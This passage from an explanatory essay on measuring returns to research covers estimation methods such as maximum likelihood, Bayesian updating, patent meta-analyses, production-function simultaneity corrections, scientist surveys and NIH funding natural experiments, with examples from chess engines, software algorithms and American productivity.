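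Only a break in the pattern can separate the parameters. Suppose in the example a new sponsor suddenly doubles the field's effort, and the growth rate jumps from 20 to 26.4 percent. The growth rate has risen by a factor of 1.32, so λ is log 1.32 / log 2, or 0.4. The earlier growth rates then give β = 0.4 × 25/20 = 0.5. The calculation assumes the sponsor did not step in because progress was about to speed up anyway.

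Collinearity is less of a problem for growth theorists, who mostly need r, than for funders, who need separate estimates of λ and β to value a temporary grant.

### Maximum likelihood

The third method treats progress as partly a matter of luck. Erdil and colleagues consider several ways of adding chance to the law of motion, including

dA/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ dt + σ A^(−β/2) I^(λ/2) dW

The first term on the right is the original law. In the second, dW is a random shock that is as likely to be negative as positive, and σ sets the typical size of the shocks. Over a short interval, the growth of A follows a normal distribution with mean θ A^(−β) I^λ and variance σ² A^(−β) I^λ, each multiplied by the length of the interval.

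The likelihood of any trial values of θ, λ, β and σ is the product of the probabilities they imply for each observed step in A. The estimates are the values that maximize it. A run of bad luck can outweigh the trend, so this model allows A to fall and can be used with the American data.

The results depend on whether the analyst has modeled luck correctly. With λ equal to 1, the equation above implies that four times the effort brings four times the expected progress but only twice the typical shock. This makes sense if each project succeeds or fails independently, because good and bad luck then partly cancel out in a large field. If every project depends on the same breakthrough, luck doesn't cancel out, and the shock is also four times as large. Erdil and colleagues report that their estimates of λ, β and r change substantially depending on which of these two assumptions they use.

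Normally distributed shocks also make sudden large improvements very unlikely. Stockfish had such an improvement in 2020, when it began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. For chess, Erdil and colleagues therefore used a wider family of distributions that allows occasional large upward jumps.

#### American productivity

The best fit for the United States between 1948 and 2014 has a λ of 1.33, a β of 5.42 and an r of about 0.25. Erdil and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with the bootstrap, repeating the fit 100 times on randomly resampled data. The standard error was 0.82 for λ and 2.5 for β.

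The standard error of r was 17.4, about seventy times the estimate. In theory it is infinite, because r has β in its denominator and estimates of β are sometimes close to zero. In 6 of the 100 repetitions λ was negative, which would mean that research slows progress. Without those six, the median r was still 0.25 and the standard error fell to 0.056. So the American record gives a fairly precise estimate of r if we assume that λ is positive, but almost no information otherwise.

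The record offers little support for the assumption that effort has an influence. A likelihood ratio test does not reject the hypothesis that it has none (p = 0.13). The 6 negative results out of 100 correspond to a similar p-value, 0.06 one-sided or 0.12 two-sided. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who thinks the growing number of researchers drove American productivity must have other reasons. They add that the result strengthens Guzey and colleagues' criticism of how Bloom and colleagues measure effort.

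Their conclusion about the data is fair, but the test was weak. With a standard error of 0.82, it would usually fail to detect a λ of 1, the value Bloom and colleagues assumed. We would expect this failure from an effort series that rose so smoothly, whether or not research matters.

The agreement between the three American estimates, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.32, is weak evidence that they are accurate, because they all use essentially the same two series and mainly reflect how much faster effort grew than productivity over the long run. If the effort series includes the wrong activities, all three estimates are wrong.

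#### Computer chess

The amount of testing on Fishtest varied much more independently of Stockfish's efficiency, and there are 255 measurements of A. The likelihood fit gives λ = 0.39 (standard error 0.08), β = 0.48 (0.07) and r = 0.83 (0.15). The hypothesis that effort has no influence is rejected at p = 0.004.

When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the record, the version with effort gave the remaining data a probability about 16 times as high as the version without it did. This is helpful but modest evidence, and it depends on where they divided the data. They chose 80 percent so that the 2020 jump fell in the first part. With an earlier division, the comparison favored whichever version happened to give a jump a higher probability.

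An r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15 is compatible with values from about 0.5 to 1.1. The count of tests is also a narrow measure of effort because it leaves out the research on neural networks elsewhere that made the 2020 leap possible. Erdil and colleagues also did not correct for the possibility that people run more tests when progress looks promising.

Despite these gaps, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this work by Epoch AI, the research group that did it, gives the chess estimate more weight than the group's estimates for other software because the chess data are much better. That seems right for software in which small, frequent improvements can be tested quickly, but it is less clear that chess is a good guide to fields where one experiment takes months.

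### Bayesian updating

For most software, nobody has recorded progress month by month. A typical source reports only how much more efficient programs became over a decade or two, which gives one growth rate for estimating three or more unknown parameters. Maximum likelihood cannot give a unique estimate from that, because infinitely many combinations of parameters fit equally well.

The Bayesian method fills the gap with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters that describes what the analyst believes before seeing the data. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing them:

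posterior probability of (θ, λ, β, σ) ∝ prior probability × likelihood

The likelihood comes from the same random law of motion as before. The prior has a large influence on the estimate when there is only one observation, but little when there is plenty of data, and the estimate is then close to the maximum likelihood estimate.

Erdil and colleagues gave λ and β separate, wide priors over the positive numbers, each with a median of 1 and a 90 percent interval from 0.08 to 12.7. The prior for r also has a median of 1, with a 90 percent interval from 0.03 to 37.5. They then updated these priors on a single growth rate in each of four fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training an AI system by trial and reward), programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints). They measured effort by the number of different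 authors who published on each subject.

| Field and period | Efficiency doubles every | Ratio of growth rates | Posterior median of r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

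Erdil and colleagues made these estimates in 2024, using records that end in 2022 or earlier. The upper end of the prior interval for r was about 1,400 times the lower end, and one observation reduced that ratio to 3 for computer vision and 13 for linear programming. The range for λ narrowed much less. For computer vision it still runs from 0.29 to 6.0, because an average growth rate gives some information about the ratio of λ to β but very little about their sizes.

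Only the interval for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. According to Epoch AI's summary, none of the four medians is significantly above 1, which does not match the interval in the paper. But the output figure for logic solvers is the crudest of the four. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling from the usual doubling time for hardware and a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. The estimate of r is high because it combines that figure with slow growth in the field. The ratio in the table implies that the number of authors grew by about 8 percent a year, hardly faster than the roughly 7 percent in linear programming, where efficiency grew less than a third as fast.

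The measures of efficiency also differ. Epoch AI points out that the computer vision figure concerns the computing needed to train a system, while the reinforcement learning figure concerns the amount of experience a system needs to learn. A higher r in one row than in another therefore does not show that research yields greater returns in that field.

Counting authors leaves out the computing that researchers use for experiments, and this omission probably matters most in computer vision. Efficiency in that field grew at a continuous rate of about 92 percent a year, while the number of authors grew at about 64 percent. If effort including computing also grew at 92 percent, the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth would be 1 instead of 1.45.

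The prior also affects these results in ways the intervals do not show. It allows only positive values of λ, so the method cannot test whether effort matters, which was in doubt for American productivity. It also treats steady exponential growth of both effort and efficiency as the typical case, which is the condition under which dividing the growth rates works. As expected, then, the medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning nearly match the ratios. In chess, the one field where a longer record allows a check, the ratio was almost three times too high.

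Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is also sensitive to the prior's guess at how fast each field should have progressed at first. When actual progress falls short of that guess, the method attributes part of the shortfall to a low r. They still prefer the Bayesian estimate to a bare ratio because both rely on the same model and the Bayesian estimate at least shows some of the uncertainty. That is a good reason to use it, provided the reader also sees how the result changes with a different prior.

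### Older estimates from patents

Economists were estimating λ and β, usually with patents as the output, long before anyone measured the efficiency of software. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) collects eleven sets of these estimates from studies published between 1984 and 2006. The values of λ range from 0.10 to 0.85, and in nine of the eleven sets they are all below 0.5.

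Six of the sets have no estimate for the effect of existing knowledge. The other five measure it with the exponent φ, which is 1 − β. Converted into β, their estimates run from −0.44, which would mean that progress gets much easier as knowledge accumulates, to 0.98. Estimates from Porter and Stern's (2000) comparison of patenting across rich countries span much of that range. The comparison seemed to support Romer when it considered each country's own stock of ideas. In its simplest version, β lies between −0.19 and 0.16. When Porter and Stern added the stock of ideas from the rest of the world, β was still only about 0.1. The value of 0.98 comes from a version that left out both that stock and any allowance for changes over time.

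For their own illustration, Besiroglu and colleagues chose a λ of 0.4 and a φ of 0.5, which gives an r of 0.8. That is very close to the estimate for Stockfish, but the range is so wide that they could have defended many other values.

Two meta-analyses, which statistically pool results from many studies, give more systematic averages. Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, found an average φ slightly below 1, so β is small and positive. An earlier version, *The Production of Knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2017), reported a confidence interval that extended above 1, so Romer's case of β = 0 was still possible. Estimates of φ tended to be higher in studies that measured knowledge by patents.

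In the companion analysis, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) found an average λ of about 0.2. At that value, doubling a field's effort would at first speed up its progress by only 15 percent. They also found some evidence of publication bias, journals' tendency to favour clear positive results, which usually makes published averages too high. However, λ tended to be larger in studies that measured effort by labour and in those that used instrumental variables to account for effort responding to success.

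Dividing one average by the other is not a reliable way to estimate r, because when β is near zero, a small error in β produces a large error in r. If λ is 0.2, for example, r is 1 when φ is 0.8, 2 when φ is 0.9, and 4 when φ is 0.95, yet all three values of φ could be described as "close to one".

A related problem appears in *What do we know about R&D spillovers and productivity?*, a meta-analysis of how research by some firms, industries or countries affects the productivity of others. This effect is different from φ, which concerns the production of new ideas. The average effect was positive, but it was too small to matter in practice in the studies with enough data to detect it reliably. The effect was large among firms, industries and countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. A pooled average can hide both weak studies and real differences between settings.

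#### Comparing patents, productivity and software

Much of the gap between a β near zero for patents and a β of 5.4 for American productivity may come from the units. Suppose that productivity is proportional to A^s, where A is the stock of ideas and s is a constant. If the law of motion holds for A, it also holds for productivity with the same λ, but β becomes β/s and r becomes s × r. For example, if doubling the stock of ideas raises productivity by 10 percent, s is 0.14. A field with a λ of 0.4, a β of 0.5 and an r of 0.8 when output is measured by the stock of ideas then has a β of 3.6 and an r of 0.11 when output is measured by productivity, even though the research is the same.

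So ranking fields by r makes little sense unless A measures the same kind of thing in each. Comparisons of λ are safer, because a change of this kind in the output scale does not affect λ, although a change in the measure of effort does. The average of 0.2 from the meta-analysis and the 0.39 from chess are both well below 1, as one would expect if researchers often duplicate each other's work. The American estimate of 1.33 is higher, but its standard error of 0.82 makes it compatible with either. For a new field with no usable record, a λ between 0.2 and 0.5 is a better starting point than the 1 that Bloom and colleagues assumed, but there is no comparable default for β.

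### Which method to use

With only two readings of each series, the ratio of growth rates is a reasonable first guess at r, but it can be wrong by a factor of three or more, and it is useless if effort barely changed. Evidence that progress was speeding up or slowing down shows the direction of the error, so it is worth looking for before using the ratio. If other work supplies a plausible range for λ, one can use a third reading of A to solve for β at each end of the range.

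If a decision depends on the estimate and the record has fewer than five readings, the Bayesian method is better than a bare ratio. The priors should be wide, and they should not be based on the record being analyzed, because that would count the same evidence twice. The analyst should also repeat the calculation with a prior centered on slower progress. If the median changes by more than the analyst can tolerate, the data are too limited to support the decision.

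Before fitting a model to a long record, an analyst should check the correlation ρ between the logarithms of effort and output. If n(1 − ρ²) is only a handful, no method will separate λ from β. The analyst should then report an estimate of r and state that it assumes λ is positive. More years on the same trend will add little information, but a year in which a budget suddenly doubled or collapsed for reasons unrelated to the field's progress may add more than decades of steady growth.

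Regression is a good first method when the correlation is low enough and A rises in every interval, because it is hard to get wrong and provides a benchmark for more elaborate methods. Maximum likelihood makes better use of the same data if the analyst has a good idea of how luck works in the field, and unlike regression, it can handle a series that sometimes falls. If the two methods disagree by more than their standard errors, Erdil and colleagues' experience suggests first checking the assumptions about luck, by refitting the model with shocks shared by all projects and with a distribution that allows sudden leaps.

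## Why effort that follows productivity biases the estimate

Even a method that fits the record well can give the wrong λ, because the people who decide how much research to do know things that the analyst does not. Suppose the head of a laboratory sees a promising unpublished result and hires more staff. Progress speeds up, partly because of the new staff and partly because the idea was good. The analyst sees only that hiring and progress rose together, and credits the new staff with the whole speedup. Economists call this simultaneity.

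Economists first met this problem when studying ordinary production. The online textbook chapter *Production Functions and Productivity* explains that a firm which knows it is having a productive year will hire more labour, so labour is correlated with the part of output that the analyst cannot explain. According to the chapter, Marschak and Andrews (1944) concluded in *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production* that ordinary least squares cannot recover the parameters of a production function, the equation that links a firm's output to its inputs.

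The biased estimate can look sensible. Hoch (1958), in *Simultaneous Equation Bias in the Context of the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, showed that under some assumptions the estimated elasticities of the inputs tend to add up to about one, whatever their true values. A sum of one means that doubling every input doubles output, which many economists expect.

### A worked case

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst compares many research fields with the same knowledge stock, so that differences in A play no part. In each field

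log growth rate of A = constant + λ log I + ω

where ω is hidden productivity, everything that makes the field more or less promising and that the analyst cannot see. The true λ is 0.4. Funders can see ω, and they raise log effort by 0.5 for each unit of it. Effort also varies for reasons unrelated to ω, such as a donor's personal interests. Hidden productivity and this independent part of log effort each have a variance of 0.16, so a field one standard deviation above the average progresses about 50 percent faster for the same effort.

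A regression of log growth on log effort gives λ plus the covariance of effort with hidden productivity, divided by the variance of effort:

0.4 + (0.5 × 0.16) / (0.5² × 0.16 + 0.16) = 0.4 + 0.08/0.20 = 0.8

The estimate is 0.8, twice the true value of 0.4. The analyst would tell a funder that doubling effort speeds up progress by 74 percent, when the real figure is 32 percent. A larger sample does not remove the bias, because it only narrows the uncertainty around 0.8.

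Funders may instead spend more where the problems are harder, as when a government raises the budget for a disease because existing treatments keep failing. If log effort falls by 0.5 for each unit of ω, the bias is −0.4 and the regression gives 0, so the analyst would conclude that research in these fields achieves nothing.

The size of the bias depends on how much effort varies for reasons unrelated to productivity. If this independent variation had a variance of 1.6 instead of 0.16, the first estimate would be 0.45, which is close enough for most purposes. If it had no variance, effort would follow productivity exactly and the estimate would be 2.4.

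Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that the bias in their chess estimate could be in either direction. They looked for an instrument, a variable that changes research effort but affects output in no other way, and found none with enough data and a convincing justification. They consider the problem serious only for chess, because they found no significant effect of effort in the American productivity data even without a correction, and instruments usually add noise. But an insignificant estimate needs the correction as much as a significant one does, because the case in which the regression gives 0 shows that a real effect can disappear when funders respond to difficulty.

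Feedback from results to budgets biases the estimate when funders respond to information about future progress that is missing from the data. If they react only to past progress already recorded in A, and luck in one year is unrelated to luck in the next, then a regression that includes A accounts for their reaction.

The simple ratio of growth rates is also unaffected by some forms of feedback. On a balanced growth path, it equals r whether effort grew because of past success or for another reason. But it is wrong when hidden productivity has a trend. With λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 and effort growing at 10 percent a year, A should grow at 8 percent. If ω also rises by 0.01 a year, A grows at 10 percent, and the ratio is 1.0 instead of 0.8.

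### Tool feedback left out of the effort measure

Better research tools are an obvious source of such a trend. Suppose the analyst counts heads, L, while effective effort is A^m × L because results serve as tools. Effective effort then grows at g_L + m g_A. On a balanced growth path

g_A = r (g_L + m g_A)

and collecting the terms in g_A gives the long-run return with tools included:

g_A / g_L = r / (1 − r m)

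With r = 0.8 and m = 0.25, the ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1.0. The analyst who ignores tools interprets this as the return to research effort, although a fifth of it comes from tools.

A ratio of 1.0 is equally compatible with an r of 1 and no tool feedback, an r of 0.67 and m = 0.5, or an r of 0.5 and m = 1. A longer or more irregular record will not distinguish these cases, because β and m enter the law of motion only through the net difficulty parameter, β − λm. Even an experiment that assigned researchers to fields at random could reveal at most λ and β − λm, so it would solve the problem of simultaneity but not that of tool feedback. Separating r from m requires evidence about the tools themselves, such as how much work they save or what happens to researchers who lose access to them.

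Whether the split matters depends on the question. Writing R for the measured ratio, the formula becomes

1/R = 1/r − m

If R is 1 and new tools raise m by 0.5, then 1/R falls to 0.5 and R rises to 2. This is true for any r and m that give the original R, so a forecaster who knows the change in m doesn't need to know r and m separately. A forecaster who knows only the new level of m also needs r. If m is now 0.5, the new R is 1.33 if r was 0.8 all along, but 2 if r was 1. Equipment that researchers buy, such as computing, is easier to account for because it is recorded separately.

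### Inferring hidden productivity from other choices

Economists who study firms have spent decades on simultaneity, and their methods are the natural place to look for a remedy. They usually start from an equation of the form

log output = a_K log capital + a_L log labour + ω + noise

The firm knows ω when it makes its decisions, but neither the firm nor the analyst can foresee the noise. The coefficients a_K and a_L are elasticities.

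An analyst can avoid estimating those coefficients by regression. Hall and colleagues explain that if firms are competitive, maximize profits and have constant returns to scale, the elasticity of output with respect to labour equals labour's share of total cost, which the analyst can read from the accounts. The analyst can then calculate total factor productivity directly, but must still regress it on research spending, which the firm also chose.

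The more ambitious approach is to infer ω from something else the firm does. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu (2013), in *R&D and Productivity*, trace it to Olley and Pakes's 1996 study of telecommunications equipment makers. Olley and Pakes reasoned that if a more productive firm always invests more than a less productive firm with the same capital, the analyst can invert the relationship and write productivity, ω, as an unknown function of investment and capital.

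Estimation takes two stages. In the first, the analyst regresses output on labour and a flexible curve in investment and capital. The curve stands in for productivity, so the labour coefficient no longer picks it up. But the curve also absorbs the direct contribution of capital, which the second stage has to recover. This stage relies on how productivity changes over time:

ω this year = g(ω last year) + ξ

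Here g is the best prediction of this year's productivity from last year's, and ξ is the surprise. The firm chose this year's capital last year, before it knew the surprise. The right capital coefficient is therefore the one that leaves the surprise uncorrelated with capital.

Investment is hard to use as an indicator of productivity because many firms invest nothing in a given year, and those firms can differ widely in productivity. Levinsohn and Petrin (2003) used purchases of materials instead. Firms buy materials all the time and can adjust their orders quickly, so these purchases reflect current productivity more closely.

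Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer (2015) pointed out a flaw in the first stage of both methods. In the model, two firms with the same capital, prices and purchases of materials have the same productivity. But then they should also hire the same amount of labour, which leaves no variation in labour from which to estimate its coefficient. Their solution was to use the first stage only to remove the noise from output, and to estimate the coefficients on labour and capital together in the second stage.

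#### Dynamic panel methods

Dynamic panel methods, which Blundell and Bond applied to production functions in 2000, do not try to infer ω from the firm's choices. They assume instead that productivity carries over from year to year in a fixed proportion ρ, apart from permanent differences between firms, which one can remove by looking at changes. Applied to the research fields of the worked case, with y for the log growth rate of A and i for log effort, the method subtracts ρ times last year's equation from this year's:

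y(t) − ρ y(t−1) = λ [i(t) − ρ i(t−1)] + ξ(t) + constant

The persistent part of hidden productivity has dropped out, leaving only this year's surprise. Effort this year may respond to that surprise, so an ordinary regression is still biased. Last year's effort can serve as the instrument because it could not have responded to the surprise. In a large enough sample, the method recovers the true λ of 0.4, even though funders follow productivity.

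The method works only if last year's effort helps to predict the bracket on the right. Suppose that 90 percent of both hidden productivity and the independent part of effort carries over each year. The bracket then contains only this year's news, which no earlier figure can predict, so the method cannot estimate λ. If the two rates of persistence differ slightly, it gives an unreliable estimate. This outcome is likely because research budgets and a field's prospects both change slowly.

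### When research itself changes productivity

The standard versions of all these methods assume that the prediction g depends on last year's productivity and on nothing the firm did to improve it. That may be acceptable for estimating only the labour coefficient, but not for measuring the return to research. Regressing the resulting productivity estimates on research spending would contradict the assumption used to produce them.

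Doraszelski and Jaumandreu changed the equation to

ω this year = g(ω last year, R&D last year) + ξ

They left the shape of g open and used a separate version for firms that did no research. The law of motion, in yearly steps, is a special case. Under this equation, unlike with the knowledge stock that Griliches built from past spending, two firms with identical research budgets can end up with different productivity because one had better luck, which carries forward.

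Adding research to the Olley–Pakes method is difficult. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu report that Buettner (2005) could prove that investment still reveals productivity only by assuming that last year's productivity and research affect the future through a single combined index. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu instead infer productivity from the firm's choice of labour. A profit-maximizing firm hires labour until another hour is worth no more than it costs. If one knows the form of the production function, one can solve this condition for ω from the firm's hours, capital, wages and prices. This step doesn't require estimating an unknown curve, so the method is simpler and avoids the flaw that Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer found.

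#### The Spanish firms

The data cover 1,870 Spanish manufacturing firms in nine industries between 1990 and 1999. Unusually, they include each firm's wages and prices. The method requires labour to adjust quickly, and Doraszelski and Jaumandreu argue that it did in Spain, where temporary workers made up 14 to 33 percent of the workforce in these industries.

The correction lowered the labour coefficient considerably in eight of the nine industries, as one would expect if productive firms hire more. In chemicals, for example, the labour coefficient fell from 0.24 to 0.12, while the capital coefficient rose from 0.06 to 0.13.

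They found that research explains much of the difference in productivity between firms. In industries with moderate or high levels of research, the firms that did research accounted for 65 to 90 percent of productivity growth. The return to research was often twice the return to physical capital. Research was also risky because, depending on the industry, between 25 and 75 percent of the variance in productivity came from changes that firms could not foresee when they set their research budgets. This fits a warning from Hall and colleagues that the return to research is not constant. Firms probably choose budgets whose expected return is close to their cost of capital, but the actual return can be very different.

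Productivity was also less persistent than in studies based on a knowledge stock, and it responded more to new research. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu conclude that old knowledge is hard to keep and new knowledge easy to add.

In many cases, research raised future productivity more in firms that were already productive. If the law of motion is taken literally, this implies a negative β, so progress gets easier as A grows. But comparing firms is a poor test of whether a field is running out of easy ideas, because productivity here includes factors such as good management, and a well-managed firm may make better use of its researchers.

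The results passed some tests and failed others. At the 5 percent level, the data did not reject in any industry the basic condition that surprises are uncorrelated with the instruments. But in metals and in food, the labour and capital coefficients implied by hiring decisions differed significantly from those in the production function. More worryingly, purchases of materials should reveal the same productivity as hours of labour, yet when Doraszelski and Jaumandreu used materials instead, the data rejected the basic condition in four of the nine industries. They suspect errors in the measured wages and prices. So even with data this detailed, the size of the research effect is less certain than its existence.

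### Do the assumptions hold for research?

Applying these methods to research organizations requires a panel, meaning records of many laboratories, firms or fields over several years. A time series for one country or one chess engine is not enough. With a panel, the validity of the estimates depends on three assumptions about how people choose effort.

The timing assumption is that firms make research decisions before the surprise in productivity. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu allow a productive firm to do more research, since they control for last year's productivity, but they cannot allow a firm to increase its research because it expects next year's productivity to jump. This is common in research. Specialists can see from a new microscope or a surprising first result that a field is about to become more productive, before any of its measured output has changed. Publication delays add to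 the problem, because the "surprise" in this year's papers may be something the laboratory discovered two years ago and has been hiring for ever since. Dating findings by when researchers made them helps, if laboratory records allow it, but it does not remove the bias from changes that specialists correctly anticipated.

Timing also matters for the indicator of productivity. Hours of temporary labour can follow productivity closely, but a laboratory with three-year grants and fixed contracts cannot quickly add staff when productivity rises. Its head count reflects expectations about productivity from when the grant began. Computing rented by the hour would probably be a better indicator.

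Methods that infer productivity from a firm's choices also assume that only one hidden variable drives the indicator, apart from things the analyst can measure. Research budgets depend on how promising the work is, but also on how well the applicant writes proposals, who sits on the committee and what is fashionable. In the worked case, hidden productivity accounts for only a fifth of the variance in log effort. An analyst who inferred productivity from effort would mistake the other four fifths for differences in productivity, when that variation could have been used to estimate λ. The indicator therefore has to be a choice other than research effort that follows productivity closely, while effort still varies for independent reasons.

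The third assumption is that the indicator always rises with productivity. Firms that maximize profits have a reason to behave this way, but funders may not. A funder might neglect a problem that looks hopeless, spend heavily when it begins to look solvable, and withdraw when it is nearly solved. The same budget then corresponds to two different levels of productivity. If a foundation gives every successful applicant the same amount, the grant amounts cannot distinguish among the winners. Research spending by firms has a similar drawback, since at least 43 percent of the observations in each of the Spanish industries showed no research spending.

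Dynamic panel methods do not need the second and third assumptions, because they do not infer productivity from a choice. They still need the timing assumption, and they also assume that hidden productivity fades at a constant rate, which is not true of a field that stagnates for years and then takes off after one discovery.

### Asking scientists what funding is worth to them

Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, argue that the standard methods fail for academic science because scientists often cannot buy inputs at a market price, they face large costs when they change direction, and nobody has a good measure of the knowledge they produce. Their alternative is to ask scientists how much they would pay for more inputs.

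The simplest example is a producer who makes α units of output from each unit of input and sells them at a price p. Each additional unit of input is harder to obtain than the last. If someone offers one extra unit from outside the usual market, the producer will still obtain as much as before and will gain pα from the extra unit, so pα is the most the producer would pay for it. Asking the producer for that maximum and dividing it by p gives α, without any data on output. The method fails if the producer can buy any amount of input at a fixed price, because nobody would pay more than that price and the answer would reflect the price instead of the productivity. It is plausible that scientists find each additional unit of funding harder to obtain, since raising more money usually takes more time away from research.

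The survey went to 131,672 professors at large American research institutions, and Bertolotti and colleagues used the answers of 4,003. The professors stated what salary they would accept in return for $250,000 or $1 million of extra guaranteed research funding over five years, for the removal of all administrative duties, or for 20 more hours of these duties a month. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

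These answers also depend on preferences. A professor might pay a lot for funding because she is very productive or because she cares more than others about her discoveries. Bertolotti and colleagues therefore let preferences vary with an index of each person's observable characteristics, such as rank, age and type of research. The method attributes any remaining difference in preferences to productivity, so it still assumes there is only one hidden variable.

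#### What the survey found

Scientists' beliefs about their own productivity imply that, within broad fields, a researcher at the 90th percentile is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. After allowing for other characteristics, the ratio is still about 29. For manufacturing firms it is usually between 1.5 and 5. If log productivity is normally distributed, the variance of 0.16 in the worked case corresponds to a ratio of about 2.8, and a ratio of 29 corresponds to a variance of about 1.7. Hidden productivity could therefore cause a much larger bias in comparisons between scientists. With the same response of 0.5 and the same independent variation in effort as in the worked case, a true elasticity of 0.4 would be estimated at nearly 1.9. If independent variation in effort increased in the same proportion as the variance of log productivity, however, the estimate would again be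 0.8.

The study also suggests that effort follows productivity. More productive researchers have more inputs on average, and the correlation between researchers' actual inputs and the optimal inputs under the model is generally between 0.4 and 0.8. This evidence may be partly circular, because the model estimates productivity partly from the inputs that researchers plan to use.

One calculation fits less well with the idea that effort follows productivity. The variance of productivity alone equals 80 percent of the variance in log output, but the figure drops to 46 percent when Bertolotti and colleagues add the terms for how productivity varies with inputs, so those terms must be negative overall. The terms can be negative even if productive scientists have more money and time, because they also weight each input by how heavily the researcher relies on it.

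Resources also depend on things other than productivity. Women had about one hour less research time a week and $10,000 less funding a year than they would under the model's allocation. Researchers with strong records of grants and publications had somewhat more than their estimated productivity justified. But such characteristics explained little of the misallocation, so a funder could not correct it from CVs alone.

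According to the model, moving funding and duties between researchers in the same broad field could raise scientific output by about 130 to 160 percent. Achieving the same gain without changing who gets what would require total research budgets to rise by about 40 percent, or roughly $14 billion a year. Bertolotti and colleagues treat the figures for dispersion and potential gains as plausible upper bounds.

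These answers need caution because they are hypothetical and only 3.3 percent of the people contacted completed the survey. The checks are fairly reassuring. Respondents had publications and grants similar to those of the other professors. Bertolotti and colleagues also asked what people would pay for home internet, which should be unrelated to scientific productivity, and found only a small relationship with what they would pay for research inputs. But these checks cannot show whether scientists judge their own productivity correctly, since a confident researcher may give the same answer as a productive one.

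The method is more useful for choosing between researchers than for estimating the return to a whole field. It assumes that each scientist's output doubles when funding and research time both double, so it does not estimate λ, and it leaves out the possibility that discoveries make later ones harder. It also cannot separate the effect of a scientist's ability from that of earlier grants, which may have paid for a better laboratory and a stronger team. If earlier grants explain a scientist's productivity today, that productivity is a return on past funding, which a survey taken at one moment cannot measure.

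## Using funding shocks and changes in access to find cause and effect

The methods for firms rely on assumptions about how people choose their research effort. A natural experiment needs fewer such assumptions because it uses a change that happened for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was. If a laboratory receives money because of an administrative accident, the funder's skill at picking good ideas cannot explain what the laboratory achieves afterwards.

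Some natural experiments change how much money researchers have. This changes effort, I, in the law of motion, and the analyst observes what the extra effort produces. Other experiments leave spending alone and change whether later researchers can use an existing result. These experiments measure what the knowledge stock, A, contributes to further research.

### Applicants on either side of the funding line

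The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scores grant applications and funds them in order of score until the money runs out. The worst score that still wins a grant is called the payline. Reviewers see little difference between applications just on either side of the payline, but only those on one side get funded. Comparing these applicants removes most of the bias that arises when funders pick better researchers.

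In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied applicants for the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, a 7 percent increase, which implies that recipients would have published about 14 papers without it.

The apparent cost to the NIH of $1.7 million for one extra paper is an overestimate if rejected applicants found money elsewhere. Jacob and Lefgren point out that they could do so if funders compete to support good researchers, and that one would then expect the grants to have a small effect. If rejected applicants raised an average of $1.2 million from other sources, for example, the winners would have only $0.5 million more than the losers, so the extra paper would have cost $0.5 million. To make this correction, an analyst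 needs to know each applicant's total funding, which one agency's records don't contain.

Comparing applicants who won a grant with those who didn't can also miss the grant's effect on what other funders support. If the NIH supports a biologist whom a foundation would otherwise have funded, the foundation can support someone else. That person's papers result from the NIH grant, but they don't count towards the output of either group. So the comparison can find that a grant makes little difference to the person who wins it even when a larger NIH budget would make a substantial difference to the field.

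Five years is also short for measuring feedback. Another laboratory has to read the new paper, think of a follow-up, find money for it and publish, and most of that happens after the count ends.

### Windfalls for whole research areas

Comparing research areas instead of individuals avoids part of the problem of replacement funding, because a grant that moves from one cancer researcher to another stays in the same area. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used the NIH's paylines to compare areas. It defined an area as a combination of a disease, a scientific field and a year, such as research on cell signalling in cancer in 1990. The NIH's structure makes such areas easy to define, because each of its 27 institutes and centres is typically responsible for a disease or part of the body, while about 180 committees, each specializing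 in a scientific topic, score the applications.

About half of the applications very close to the payline should win a grant, but some research areas do better by luck. If ten applications on cell signalling in cancer fall in this narrow window and seven succeed, the area has received two more grants than expected. Azoulay and colleagues call these extra grants a windfall and use the windfall as an instrument for the area's total funding.

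They also control for anything that affects all research on a disease in a given year, such as a rise in cancer cases, and anything that affects a scientific field across all diseases. These controls don't account for a field becoming promising for one disease in particular. The success of the leukaemia drug Gleevec, for example, may have drawn both public and private money into research on cell signalling in cancer. The windfall is meant to deal with this case, because luck near the payline should be unrelated to the area's prospects.

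The outcome is the number of patents held by drug and biotechnology firms between 1980 and 2012. Azoulay and colleagues linked each grant to the papers it supported, and those papers to the patents that cited them, whatever the disease and however long the delay. They also counted patents on related subjects that cited no NIH research. The wider count matters because public money may replace research that firms would have done anyway, in which case the total number of patents would not rise.

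An additional $10 million of NIH funding raised the total number of patents by 2.7, or about one patent for every two to three grants. Half of these patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so a study that counted only cancer patents from cancer grants would miss a large part of the effect.

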